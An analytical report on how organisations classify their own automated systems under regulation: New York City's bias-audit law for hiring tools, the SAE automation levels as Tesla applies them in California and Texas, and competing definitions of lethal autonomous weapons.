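Under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers judge for themselves whether it covers their software. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It applies to "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores CVs. An employer that uses one for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool.

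The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. If it passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7 (21/30). American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look more closely for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

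### How the city narrowed the test

The City Council passed the law in late 2021. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes it, the law covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, held two rounds of rule-making and public comment and postponed the start twice. Its final rules, from April 2023, cover a tool only if the employer does one of three things with its score, ranking or other simplified output:

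- relies on it alone;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule a conclusion that rests on other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose an employer gives the software's score a weight of 30% and gives an interview and a work sample 35% each. The rules don't cover this tool, even though a score that counts for nearly a third of a decision probably assists it substantially in the ordinary sense of the words. If the employer raises the score to 40% and lowers the other two to 30%, the rules do cover it. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. An employer can also make an honest mistake about whether it is covered. If it interviews only the 20 applicants with the highest scores, it relies on the score alone at that stage, whatever weights it uses afterwards.

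Employers had practical reasons to want a narrow rule. The law places duties on employers, not the vendors that supply most of these tools (though one applicant has sued a vendor, Workday, for discrimination). Employers and their auditors usually cannot inspect the vendor's training data. A posted audit with a low ratio may also help someone sue the employer. A narrow rule also gives employers an incentive to rely less on software, which *Null Compliance* acknowledges as a possible benefit.

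The research institute Data & Society commented on the second draft in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, which described the law as making employers account for how their systems treat actual job seekers. *Null Compliance*, which researchers from the institute later worked on, argues that the final test gives employers too much room to avoid this. The paper proposes instead to cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. That test would cover too much where recruiters ignore the score, but inspectors could apply it more easily.

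### The search for posted audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023. After an hour's training, they spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything they had missed.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
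|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The 5% figure may be too high for employers of this kind, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers they already knew had posted audits. Most of the other employers on the list had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the sample is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

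The researchers list seven possible explanations for a missing document, and only some of them involve a violation. They therefore reject the conclusion that 95% of these employers were breaking the law.

| The employer... | Would that break the law? |
|---|---|
| does not use such a tool | No |
| uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the tool meets the test |
| has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
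| is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| has an audit but keeps it private to limit legal risk | Yes, if the tool meets the test |
| sends its notices by email or post | No, but the audit summary must still be public |
| has posted the documents where few people would find them | Possibly, because the summary must be conspicuous |

The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that has posted nothing is violating the law or is exempt. To calculate a compliance rate, they would need to know how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, and the law gives outsiders no way to find out. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

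Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two of the other three supplied audits that the students had missed. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Its audit was missing because of the law, which was arguably a good result if the tool was biased. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its software was not a covered tool.

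The posted audits were suspiciously favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer might reasonably prefer the fine to posting an unfavourable audit. At the maximum of $1,500 a day, one continuous violation would cost $547,500 a year, while a federal discrimination case could cost much more.

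### The state checks the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the first two years of enforcement and called the city's system ineffective. The DCWP had examined the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that these problems concerned the quality and methods of the audits, the auditors' independence and the public posting. They work for a firm that sells bias audits and gains if employers expect stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings agrees with DLA Piper's. They also report that the DCWP took the 32 names from lists of companies with posted audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil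 Liberties Union. The state's finding therefore shows that the DCWP checked those companies poorly, but it doesn't show how many companies without posted audits wrongly considered themselves exempt.

The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. But complaints are a poor measure of compliance. When state auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. As in California, applicants who receive no notice also have little reason to complain.

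The DCWP accepted ten of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly and to consult the city's technology office, which it had seldom asked for help. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that this included help deciding whether a tool was covered. But the DCWP declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had identified.

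The DCWP's approach may be changing. It has more staff and money, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) tells companies to inventory their automated hiring tools before the DCWP contacts them. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) mentions a policy statement by three city agencies on AI enforcement. So far the change is clearer in pricing and subscriptions than in hiring, where the Washington Legal Foundation still described "quiet enforcement activity" in August 2026.

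### Colorado's broader test

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that made a consequential decision about someone, such as whether to hire them, or were a "substantial factor" in making it. A factor was substantial if it assisted the decision and could change the outcome. It did not have to outweigh the other factors, so the score with a 30% weight would have counted.

The Act was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 30 June. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April while a legal challenge continued. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. That left a six-month gap after 30 June, but the attorney general said he would not enforce the old Act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's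 *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a pending challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI could delay the replacement too.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that an organisation uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect its outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Under the old Act, it was enough that the output could change the decision. If a recruiter sees a score but always ignores it, the old Act would probably have covered the software, and the new one probably doesn't. The new test is still much broader than New York City's, because a score with a 30% weight can easily decide which of two similar candidates gets the job.

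The new law also has more explicit exclusions. It excludes tools used only to summarise, organise or translate information for human review. It also excludes general chatbots that are not marketed, configured or intended for consequential decisions, provided their terms of use prohibit that use. The prohibition therefore helps a chatbot's developer, but the exclusion does not apply if an employer sets the chatbot up to choose between applicants.

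The employer's duties changed more than the test did. The old Act required steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists impact assessments among the duties the legislature removed after growing concern about overregulation. An employer will instead have to tell applicants that it uses the technology. If it rejects someone, it must explain within 30 days what part the technology played, and offer a human review where commercially reasonable.

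Colorado employers will still classify their own tools first. The attorney general may issue rules on what "materially influence" means, including presumptions and objective indicators, which could leave employers less room for interpretation. But only he can enforce the law, which covers lending, housing, insurance, health care and education as well as hiring. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

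### Wording, self-classification or weak enforcement?

Vague wording, self-classification and weak enforcement can each explain why an employer has posted no audit, but they need different remedies. To test for vagueness, researchers could give several employment lawyers the same detailed descriptions of 20 hiring processes and ask each lawyer separately which ones the law covers. If the lawyers often disagree, the wording is vague. If they agree that most of the tools are exempt, the wording is clear but narrow, and making it clearer would not produce more audits. New York City's rules may well be clear but narrow, since they settle whether the law covers the 30% score, which the phrase "substantially assist" does not settle by itself.

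An independent reviewer with access to hiring records could reveal the effect of self-classification by classifying the same employers. Honest confusion should cause errors in both directions, with some employers posting audits the law doesn't require. If nearly all the errors favour exemption, self-interest is a likelier explanation. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because nobody checked the claims of the 23 employers that said they were exempt, and fewer than one in ten of the employers contacted completed it.

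Suppose a reviewer examined 100 of the 373 employers with no posted audit and found that 40 used no scoring tool, 45 used one that the rules exempt, and 15 used one that the rules cover. The narrow rule would then account for three times as many missing audits as violations would, and the city would get more audits by changing the rule than by fining employers. If instead 15 used an exempt tool and 45 used a covered one, the city should start with enforcement.

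The 32 companies already provide some evidence about enforcement, separate from the question of coverage. They had all posted audits, so a dispute over whether the law covered them cannot explain why the DCWP found so much less than the state. To test the effect of enforcement on employers that have posted nothing, the DCWP could inspect a random half of them without changing the wording of the rules. If audits then appeared mainly in the inspected half, weak enforcement was part of the reason they had been missing. The inspectors would also have to record which employers stopped using their tools or gave the score less weight, because those employers would still have no audit to post.

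Sources disagree on whether the DCWP can investigate proactively. *Null Compliance* says the law gives it no power to do so, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but the DCWP rarely uses it. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner has subpoena authority, at least in the DCWP's general work.

Once Colorado's law takes effect, researchers could also compare employers' notices in Denver and New York without a subpoena. If a national employer uses the same software for the same kind of job in both cities but gives notice only in Denver, the lack of notice in New York cannot mean that it has no tool. The employer must be relying on New York's narrower rule, rightly or wrongly, or ignoring the law. To see notices sent only to applicants, the researchers would have to apply for the jobs, which the Cornell students did not do.

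## Driving automation levels and the classification of driver-assistance systems

Tesla's taxi service has different legal duties in different places, as hiring software does in Denver and New York. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the company tells regulators that a person drives its cars using driver assistance. In Texas, it has registered more than a thousand cars as automated vehicles, which may carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Both states' rules refer to J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5.

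### Who watches the road

At Level 0, a person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. A Level 1 system steers or controls the speed. A Level 2 system does both, but the driver must watch the road constantly and correct its mistakes. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the entire "dynamic driving task" while it is on. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California DMV's 2026 regulations, defines this task to include steering, braking, accelerating, watching for objects and events, and responding to them, but not choosing the destination.

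Level 3 and 4 systems drive only within their operational design domain, the conditions their maker designed them for, such as motorways in dry weather. When a Level 3 system fails or reaches the limits of that domain, it signals a person to take over, so she may look away from the road but has to stay available. A Level 4 system must instead bring the car to a safe stop by itself, so its passengers can sleep. Level 5 is the same as Level 4 but without the limits on where and when the system can drive.

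The manufacturer assigns a system's level according to the role it intends the finished feature to have, not its measured performance. Suppose two companies' cars each need a person to intervene about once every 500 miles. One company sells its feature to ordinary drivers and tells them always to supervise it, so the feature is Level 2. The other is developing a driverless taxi, so its feature is Level 4, even though an employee stays behind the wheel until the software is good enough.

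J3016 states that no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level. Tests can show how often a system fails, but not whether its maker expects somebody to be watching when it does.

### Driver assistance or an unfinished driverless car

Tesla sells a feature called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which can steer, brake and follow a route through city streets while the driver supervises. The company has told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that FSD is Level 2. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, argues instead that if Tesla intends the feature to work without a driver eventually, it is already Level 4 under J3016, and the people now supervising it are testing it. As evidence of Tesla's intent, he cited the feature's name, promotional videos and the company's statements about future robotaxis. At first he wrote only that one could argue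 FSD was Level 4, but in 2021, after analysing what Tesla had told the DMV, he and the law scholar William Widen concluded that the test version was.

Bryant Walker Smith, an expert on the law of automated driving, came to a similar view in Robohub's *California’s AV testing rules apply to Tesla’s “FSD”* (2022). He distinguishes a system's functional level, which is what its developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, which is what the developer hopes it will do. He agrees with Tesla that FSD is functionally driver assistance. But he quotes J3016's statement that "it is incorrect to classify" an automated feature as driver assistance just because its road tests need a supervising driver.

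In 2016 Smith criticised Uber for testing self-driving cars in California without following the state's testing rules, but was more lenient towards Tesla. Uber called its cars self-driving and had them on the road to develop its technology, while Tesla's customers were mostly trying to get somewhere. By 2022 Tesla was also using the word "self-driving", and had given selected customers unfinished software with a warning that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". California law lets a manufacturer designate people outside the company as test drivers, and Smith thought Tesla had done so with these customers.

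California's Vehicle Code is the main obstacle to this argument because it excludes driver-assistance systems that are not capable of driving "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". Smith reads "capable" as able to drive at all, even unsafely, and compares FSD to a child who can drive a car but shouldn't. Tesla's position holds only if the word means something closer to "able to drive without anyone having to watch".

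Tesla can reasonably object to any test based on aspirations. Most carmakers presumably hope that their driver assistance will lead to automation one day, and if hope were enough, an ordinary lane-keeping feature could be Level 4. Koopman and Smith rely on more specific evidence, which is that Tesla was developing one named feature, in public, towards a goal that it advertised. Elon Musk was still describing such a goal in December 2026, when he told Tesla's shareholders that the company was very close to letting owners "fall asleep, and wake up at your destination", as Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it’s still hands-on* (2026) reports. Tesla could still reply that the product for sleeping owners will be a separate feature.

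The classification should also change what a company has to prove. Koopman says that a company testing a Level 4 system should at least follow SAE's guidance on skilled safety drivers. A company selling a Level 2 system has to show that it is acceptably safe with ordinary drivers, who grow complacent, the same automation bias seen in the radiologists. On Koopman's view, calling FSD Level 2 should require Tesla to make a different and arguably harder safety argument. In practice, the label mainly takes Tesla out of the testing rules, because no American regulator has to approve a driver-assistance feature before a company sells it.

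### A chauffeur service in the Bay Area

Two agencies regulate driverless taxis in California. A manufacturer first needs a DMV permit to put autonomous vehicles on public roads. To carry passengers, it must also apply to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) for a charter-party carrier permit, the kind that limousine companies hold, and take part in one of the CPUC's autonomous-vehicle programmes. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) explains that a company that wants to run a driverless service at full scale submits a proposal, which CPUC staff review before the commissioners vote.

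Tesla runs its Bay Area service on the charter permit alone. Pat Tsen, a senior CPUC official, said on a podcast in March 2026 that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service". She compared it to an Uber ride in which the driver happens to use FSD, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms*. Under California's rules, the person behind the wheel is the driver, not a safety monitor. Waymo also needs a charter permit. Tesla differs from its rivals in lacking the authorisation for autonomous vehicles, so it does not have the reporting duties that come with it.

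Waymo and Amazon's Zoox must tell the CPUC where each trip took place, how many miles their vehicles drove, and when a vehicle was stuck for more than two minutes or needed remote help. They must also report citations and other incidents for each trip. If there is a collision, they must report it to the CPUC and the federal road safety regulator within one day, according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*. Waymo proposed that Level 2 ride services also file quarterly reports. Electrek (2025) reports that Tesla called this burdensome.

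Some of the difference in duties makes sense. In a reply to the CPUC dated 13 February 2026, Tesla (2026) cited a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing a junction in a blackout, and that day the staff received more requests than they could handle, so cars stopped in traffic lanes and junctions. Tesla's cars had drivers and completed all their rides. A driver can move a stuck car, so the CPUC has less reason to ask Tesla about stoppages. Its failure to ask about collisions, or about how often drivers have to correct the software, is harder to justify, because those figures would show how much the driver contributes, and Tesla's classification depends on that.

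California also has special enforcement powers over companies whose cars are classified as autonomous vehicles. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several of its cars drove into active construction zones, Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* reports. The DMV called this an "imminent hazard", a term in the state's autonomous-vehicle regulations for a condition likely to cause severe injury before an investigation could finish. If a Tesla using FSD drove into the same zone, the police could ticket its driver, but the DMV's imminent-hazard power would not apply.

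In return for these duties, Waymo can remove the driver. In August 2026 it received state approval to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and to start in Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Tesla's classification spares it some paperwork, but the company has to pay a driver for every ride in the state, which is a large cost for a company that wants to sell cheap rides.

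### Accepting Level 2 and keeping "Robotaxi"

In its reply to the CPUC, Tesla agreed with the ride-hailing company Lyft that Level 2 cars should stay outside the rules for autonomous vehicles. It would accept separate rules on driver training and on telling customers in advance that a driver might use Level 2 technology, but it opposed Waymo's proposal that drivers should need each passenger's consent to use it. Tesla argued that a passenger's veto would conflict with the driver's role, because under J3016 a Level 2 driver decides when to switch the system on.

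Waymo also wanted to stop Level 2 services from calling themselves "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Tesla replied that a ban would be redundant, because state law already forbids misleading advertisements and the DMV can enforce it. Tesla also argued that a ban would go beyond the CPUC's powers over autonomous vehicles, because Tesla's cars are not autonomous vehicles. The second argument is consistent, but it has the strange effect that this proceeding could do less about a name that suggests a service drives itself when the service is less autonomous in law.

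According to a footnote in the same document, Tesla has operated an "autonomous rideshare service" in Austin, Texas, since June 2025. The Austin cars had safety monitors on board until January 2026 (Quartz, 2026). For about half a year, then, Tesla regarded its service as autonomous in Austin and as driver assistance in another city, although the cars in both had an employee on board. The employees' jobs may have differed, since a Level 2 driver operates the car, while a monitor may only be there to stop it. But passengers could hardly tell the difference, and the company decides which job the employee has.

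### California's new definition

The DMV's 2026 regulations could change this. They cover a system that is "capable of" performing the entire driving task, or that its maker designed to do so, whether or not a driver is in the seat. Under the regulations, having a person monitor the vehicle and take over when necessary does not affect whether it is an autonomous test vehicle, so Tesla cannot avoid the rules merely by employing a driver.

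However, the definition is also limited to systems that meet J3016's description of Level 3, 4 or 5, so it still depends on the manufacturer's intent. When Smith wrote in 2022, the DMV's regulations referred to an edition of J3016 without the sentence about supervised road tests. The new regulations refer to the April 2021 edition, which includes it, so a company can no longer argue that a driverless feature counts as Level 2 while it needs a test driver. But Tesla can still say that it designed FSD (Supervised), as it now calls the feature, as a finished product for drivers who watch the road.

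The published definition also lets the DMV look beyond the company's description and consider any relevant information, including demonstrations, reports from other agencies and the media. Tesla's registration in Texas and Musk's remarks to shareholders would surely be relevant. However, the Vehicle Code still excludes driver assistance that needs active monitoring, and a regulation cannot override a statute. The new wording therefore gives the DMV better grounds for reclassifying Tesla's service, but it doesn't automatically reclassify it, and Tesla would have a serious argument in court.

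The service seems not to have changed so far. *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (Teslarati, 2026) reports that the Bay Area cars still had a person in them in September 2026, after Tesla had removed its monitors from most other cities. When the CPUC opened its current rule-making in 2025, it listed ride services' use of Level 2 systems as a topic. Baker's proposed decision of 4 September 2026, which the commissioners could adopt in October at the earliest, covers exemptions, permits and airports but not Level 2. The DMV's definitions may not last, because they also cover driverless trucks, and the Teamsters union sued in August to have the truck rules repealed, as Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*.

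### Level 4 in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* defines an automated motor vehicle as one with a system capable of Level 4 or 5, but a company needs the state's authorisation only if it carries passengers or goods commercially "without a human driver". If Tesla put drivers back into its Texas cars, it would not need the authorisation, even if the software were clearly Level 4. California's rules apply to a Level 4 car whether or not it has a driver, though having one affects which permit the company needs.

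The authorisation became compulsory on 28 May 2026, and the subsidiary Tesla Robotaxi, LLC appeared in the state's system as an authorised operator that day, according to EVMagz (2026). The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026) described this as Tesla certifying its own cars at Level 4 after classifying them as Level 2.

The state's account of the procedure supports this only indirectly. According to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, an applicant acknowledges in writing that each vehicle:

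- can obey traffic law;
- has a recording device;
- has an automated driving system that complies with federal law;
- can reach a safe stop if the system fails;
- has a registration and title in Texas;
- has insurance.

The applicant must also give the state's public safety department a plan for police and rescue workers. None of these statements includes a level. Tesla implied Level 4 by applying, because that level is part of the law's definition of an automated vehicle. The Texas DMV must approve any application that meets the requirements, so the authorisation, which never expires, is not evidence that the state has tested the cars and found them to be Level 4. Quartz notes that Tesla has not explained how it arrived at that level.

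Texas relies on intervening later. If a vehicle is unsafe and its operation has caused or is likely to cause serious injury, the Texas DMV must notify the company, which gets time to correct the problem before it loses its authorisation. This system is light, but it has made public how many such cars Tesla has, which California's classification leaves hidden. In May, Tesla had registered 42 vehicles and Waymo 577. By 10 November, Tesla had 1,302 and Waymo 1,297, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026), which adds that registered vehicles are not necessarily in service.

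Tesla's Texas fleet includes 573 Cybercabs, two-seat cars without a steering wheel or pedals. The dispute over design intent doesn't arise for these cars, because nobody inside could take over. But they raise another question of self-classification, because American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, many of which assume a human driver. Tesla certified its Cybercabs as compliant, while Zoox, whose vehicles also lack driver's controls, obtained a federal exemption before charging for rides in Las Vegas. The day after the first Cybercabs went into service in September 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an audit covering about 1,000 of them. *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA wants to know whether Tesla assumed that some of the standards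 don't apply.

### What companies may call it

Rules about the names of driver-assistance systems apply regardless of automation level. In December 2025, the California DMV found that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleadingly in its marketing. An administrative law judge had recommended a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars, but the DMV gave the company 90 days to make changes instead (Condon, 2026, *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state*). Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, having already changed the name "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. On 17 February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla would keep its licences (California DMV, 2026, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*).

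On the same day, the CPUC received Tesla's argument that no new rule on "robotaxi" was needed because the DMV could already act against misleading names. Within ten days, Tesla sued to overturn the DMV's order and regain the right to use "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). Tesla is entitled to challenge the order, but if it wins, the existing law it recommended to the CPUC will be weaker than Tesla suggested.

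In Europe, Tesla has dropped the contested name and now markets the feature as Tesla Assisted Driving. The Netherlands gave it provisional approval in April 2026, and on 20 November Italy became the twelfth EU country to allow it, as Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving (TAD) lands approval in Italy, its 12th EU country* (2026) reports. A vote on EU-wide approval is due on 15 December. China partly approved the feature in early December as a Level 2 system, and drivers there must keep their hands on the wheel. European and Chinese buyers therefore get a name that describes the driver's role fairly well, without the bracketed correction that the American name needs.

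| System | Place | Class | Main duties | Public name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's ride service | Bay Area | Level 2, with a driver | Charter permit; no autonomous-vehicle reports | Robotaxi |
| Tesla's ride service | Texas | Level 4 or 5, implied by its application | State authorisation, recording device, emergency plan | Robotaxi, Cybercab |
| Waymo's ride service | California | Level 4 | DMV permit, charter permit, CPUC authorisation, trip and collision reports | Waymo |
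| Tesla's feature in private cars | United States | Level 2 | Reports of severe crashes; no approval before sale | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| Tesla's feature in private cars | Twelve EU countries | Driver assistance | Provisional approval by national authorities | Tesla Assisted Driving |
| Tesla's feature in private cars | China | Level 2 | Partial approval; hands on the wheel | Tesla Assisted Driving |

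### Crash reports and defects

At the federal level, NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving both driver assistance and automated driving, but the thresholds differ. Under its standing order, as amended in June 2025, a company has to report a Level 2 crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash was severe, for example if somebody died or went to hospital, or an airbag inflated. For Levels 3 to 5, companies must also report minor crashes that cause more than $1,000 of damage. If a car scrapes a parked van, does $3,000 of damage and hurts nobody, the company has to report it if the system was Level 4 but not if it was Level 2.

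This makes crash counts hard to interpret. By mid-January 2026, companies had reported more than 2,800 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance, according to KFI AM 640. The number would be higher if the Level 4 threshold applied. But many people use these systems, and the count doesn't account for how far they drove, so it can't show whether driver assistance is more dangerous than a driverless taxi or a car with neither technology.

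A Level 2 classification spares Tesla many of the duties that apply before an accident, but much less of the scrutiny afterwards, because NHTSA can investigate defects at any level of automation. In March 2026, it moved an investigation of FSD, covering about 3.2 million vehicles, to the last stage before a possible recall. EVXL reports that the agency was concerned about nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the system failed to detect that glare, fog or dust was impairing its cameras. NHTSA also thought that limits in Tesla's data might have led the company to report too few similar crashes.

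### Who pays when the driver was supposed to watch

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found a driver only partly to blame for a crash that happened with Tesla's Autopilot on, even though a Level 2 system requires the driver to watch the road. The driver had dropped his phone in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo. Tesla said the driver alone was responsible, because he had his foot on the accelerator and was not looking at the road.

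The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

The plaintiffs had argued, among other things, that Tesla led drivers to trust Autopilot too much, which is close to Koopman's point that a company selling driver assistance has to plan for complacent drivers. A court can use J3016 to determine what the driver was supposed to do, but not what the manufacturer should have expected drivers to do or whether the product's name made them more complacent.

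A Level 4 car may have no driver to share the blame. Texas law treats the automated driving system as the "operator" while it is on, including when judging whether the car obeyed traffic law. The police issue any citation to the company that holds the authorisation or, if there is none, to the vehicle's owner. In November 2026 Tesla invited selected customers near Austin to buy Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, for personal use. Privately owned vehicles need no authorisation, so Cybercab owners could soon receive citations for traffic violations committed while the system was driving.

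### What the levels are good for

The levels clearly describe how a person and a system divide the driving. California and Texas refer to the same edition of J3016, so "Level 4" means the same thing in both states, even though the states attach different duties to it. A driver who understands the levels knows that she must watch the road in a Level 2 car. This clarity has led researchers to propose similar levels for AI agents.

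SAE's committee wrote the levels to describe the roles of the driver and the system, not to set requirements or rank safety. A higher level does not mean that a system makes fewer mistakes. A shuttle that drives slowly along one closed street and stops whenever it meets a situation it cannot handle can be Level 4, while a system that handles thousands of miles of city traffic well may be Level 2 because it still depends on its driver to intervene at a critical moment.

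Safety figures for driver-assistance and driverless systems also measure different things. Tesla told the CPUC that a driver with FSD on is seven times less likely to have an accident. Even if that is right, the figure describes the software and an attentive driver together, and the driver may have prevented many accidents, so it would be a poor basis for removing the driver. The relevant evidence for a driverless service is its record without a driver, compared with that of human drivers on similar roads. By September 2026, Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles with only passengers on board, while Tesla had just announced its first million miles without supervision. If human drivers on those roads had a fatal crash about once every 100 million miles, Tesla's million miles would probably include no fatal crashes even if its cars were ten times as dangerous.

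## Narrow and broad definitions of autonomous weapons

Carmakers and regulators share SAE's levels, but governments have no equivalent for weapons. For more than a decade they have discussed "lethal autonomous weapons systems" under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts arms considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Its 128 parties generally decide by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others accept. The definition they choose will determine which weapons a future agreement can cover. Some of the definitions that governments have proposed probably cover no existing weapon, while others would cover guns that many navies already use.

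### China's five conditions

In a 2018 working paper for the talks, China gave lethal autonomous weapons five characteristics:

- lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill;
- full autonomy: no person intervenes or has control at any point in the task;
- impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started;
- indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target;
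- evolution: it learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

Read together, these five conditions form a cumulative definition, so a weapon must meet all of them to qualify. Adding a condition can only remove weapons from the class. If each condition applied to 80% of the weapons that choose their own targets, and the conditions were independent, about 33% would meet all five (0.8⁵). The actual share is probably close to zero, because few commanders would want a weapon that they couldn't stop and that killed regardless of the target.

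Suppose an engineer builds such a drone anyway, then adds a radio signal that makes it land. An operator can now stop it, so it no longer meets China's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, although it finds and attacks people as before. It falls outside the definition even if it fires two seconds after finding a target and the operator needs ten seconds to react. Britain's data protection rule for its intelligence services has the same weakness, because it does not apply if a person merely has an opportunity to intervene.

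If a definition of autonomous weapons requires indiscriminate effect, a ban on the weapons it covers would add very little, because international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.

### Britain and "higher-level intent"

Britain reached a similar result with one demanding condition. A Ministry of Defence definition from 2011, repeated in 2017, required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". A system ordered to keep a harbour open, for example, would have to understand the purpose of the order and choose a course of action that served it. A missile that searches for anything shaped like a tank has no such understanding, so it would not count as autonomous.

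The government also said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Under the government's definition, that promise ruled out little that anybody then knew how to build. Language models have since made the condition harder to apply, because they can turn a broad instruction into a plan, and engineers could disagree about whether the models understand the instruction.

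In April 2018 the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence criticised the definition as out of step with those of most other governments. The committee thought this limited Britain's part in the international debate and asked the government to bring its wording into line, but the government refused. By 2023, when another Lords committee examined AI in weapons, the ministry had no operational definition of an autonomous weapon. It argued that an overly narrow definition could soon go out of date and hinder international talks, a criticism that also applies to its earlier definition.

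### Selecting and engaging targets

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons by function. As Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) paraphrases the definition, an autonomous weapon can, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. Its sensors detect something such as heat, shape or movement, and its software compares the result with a stored target profile, which doesn't require the weapon to learn or understand anything.

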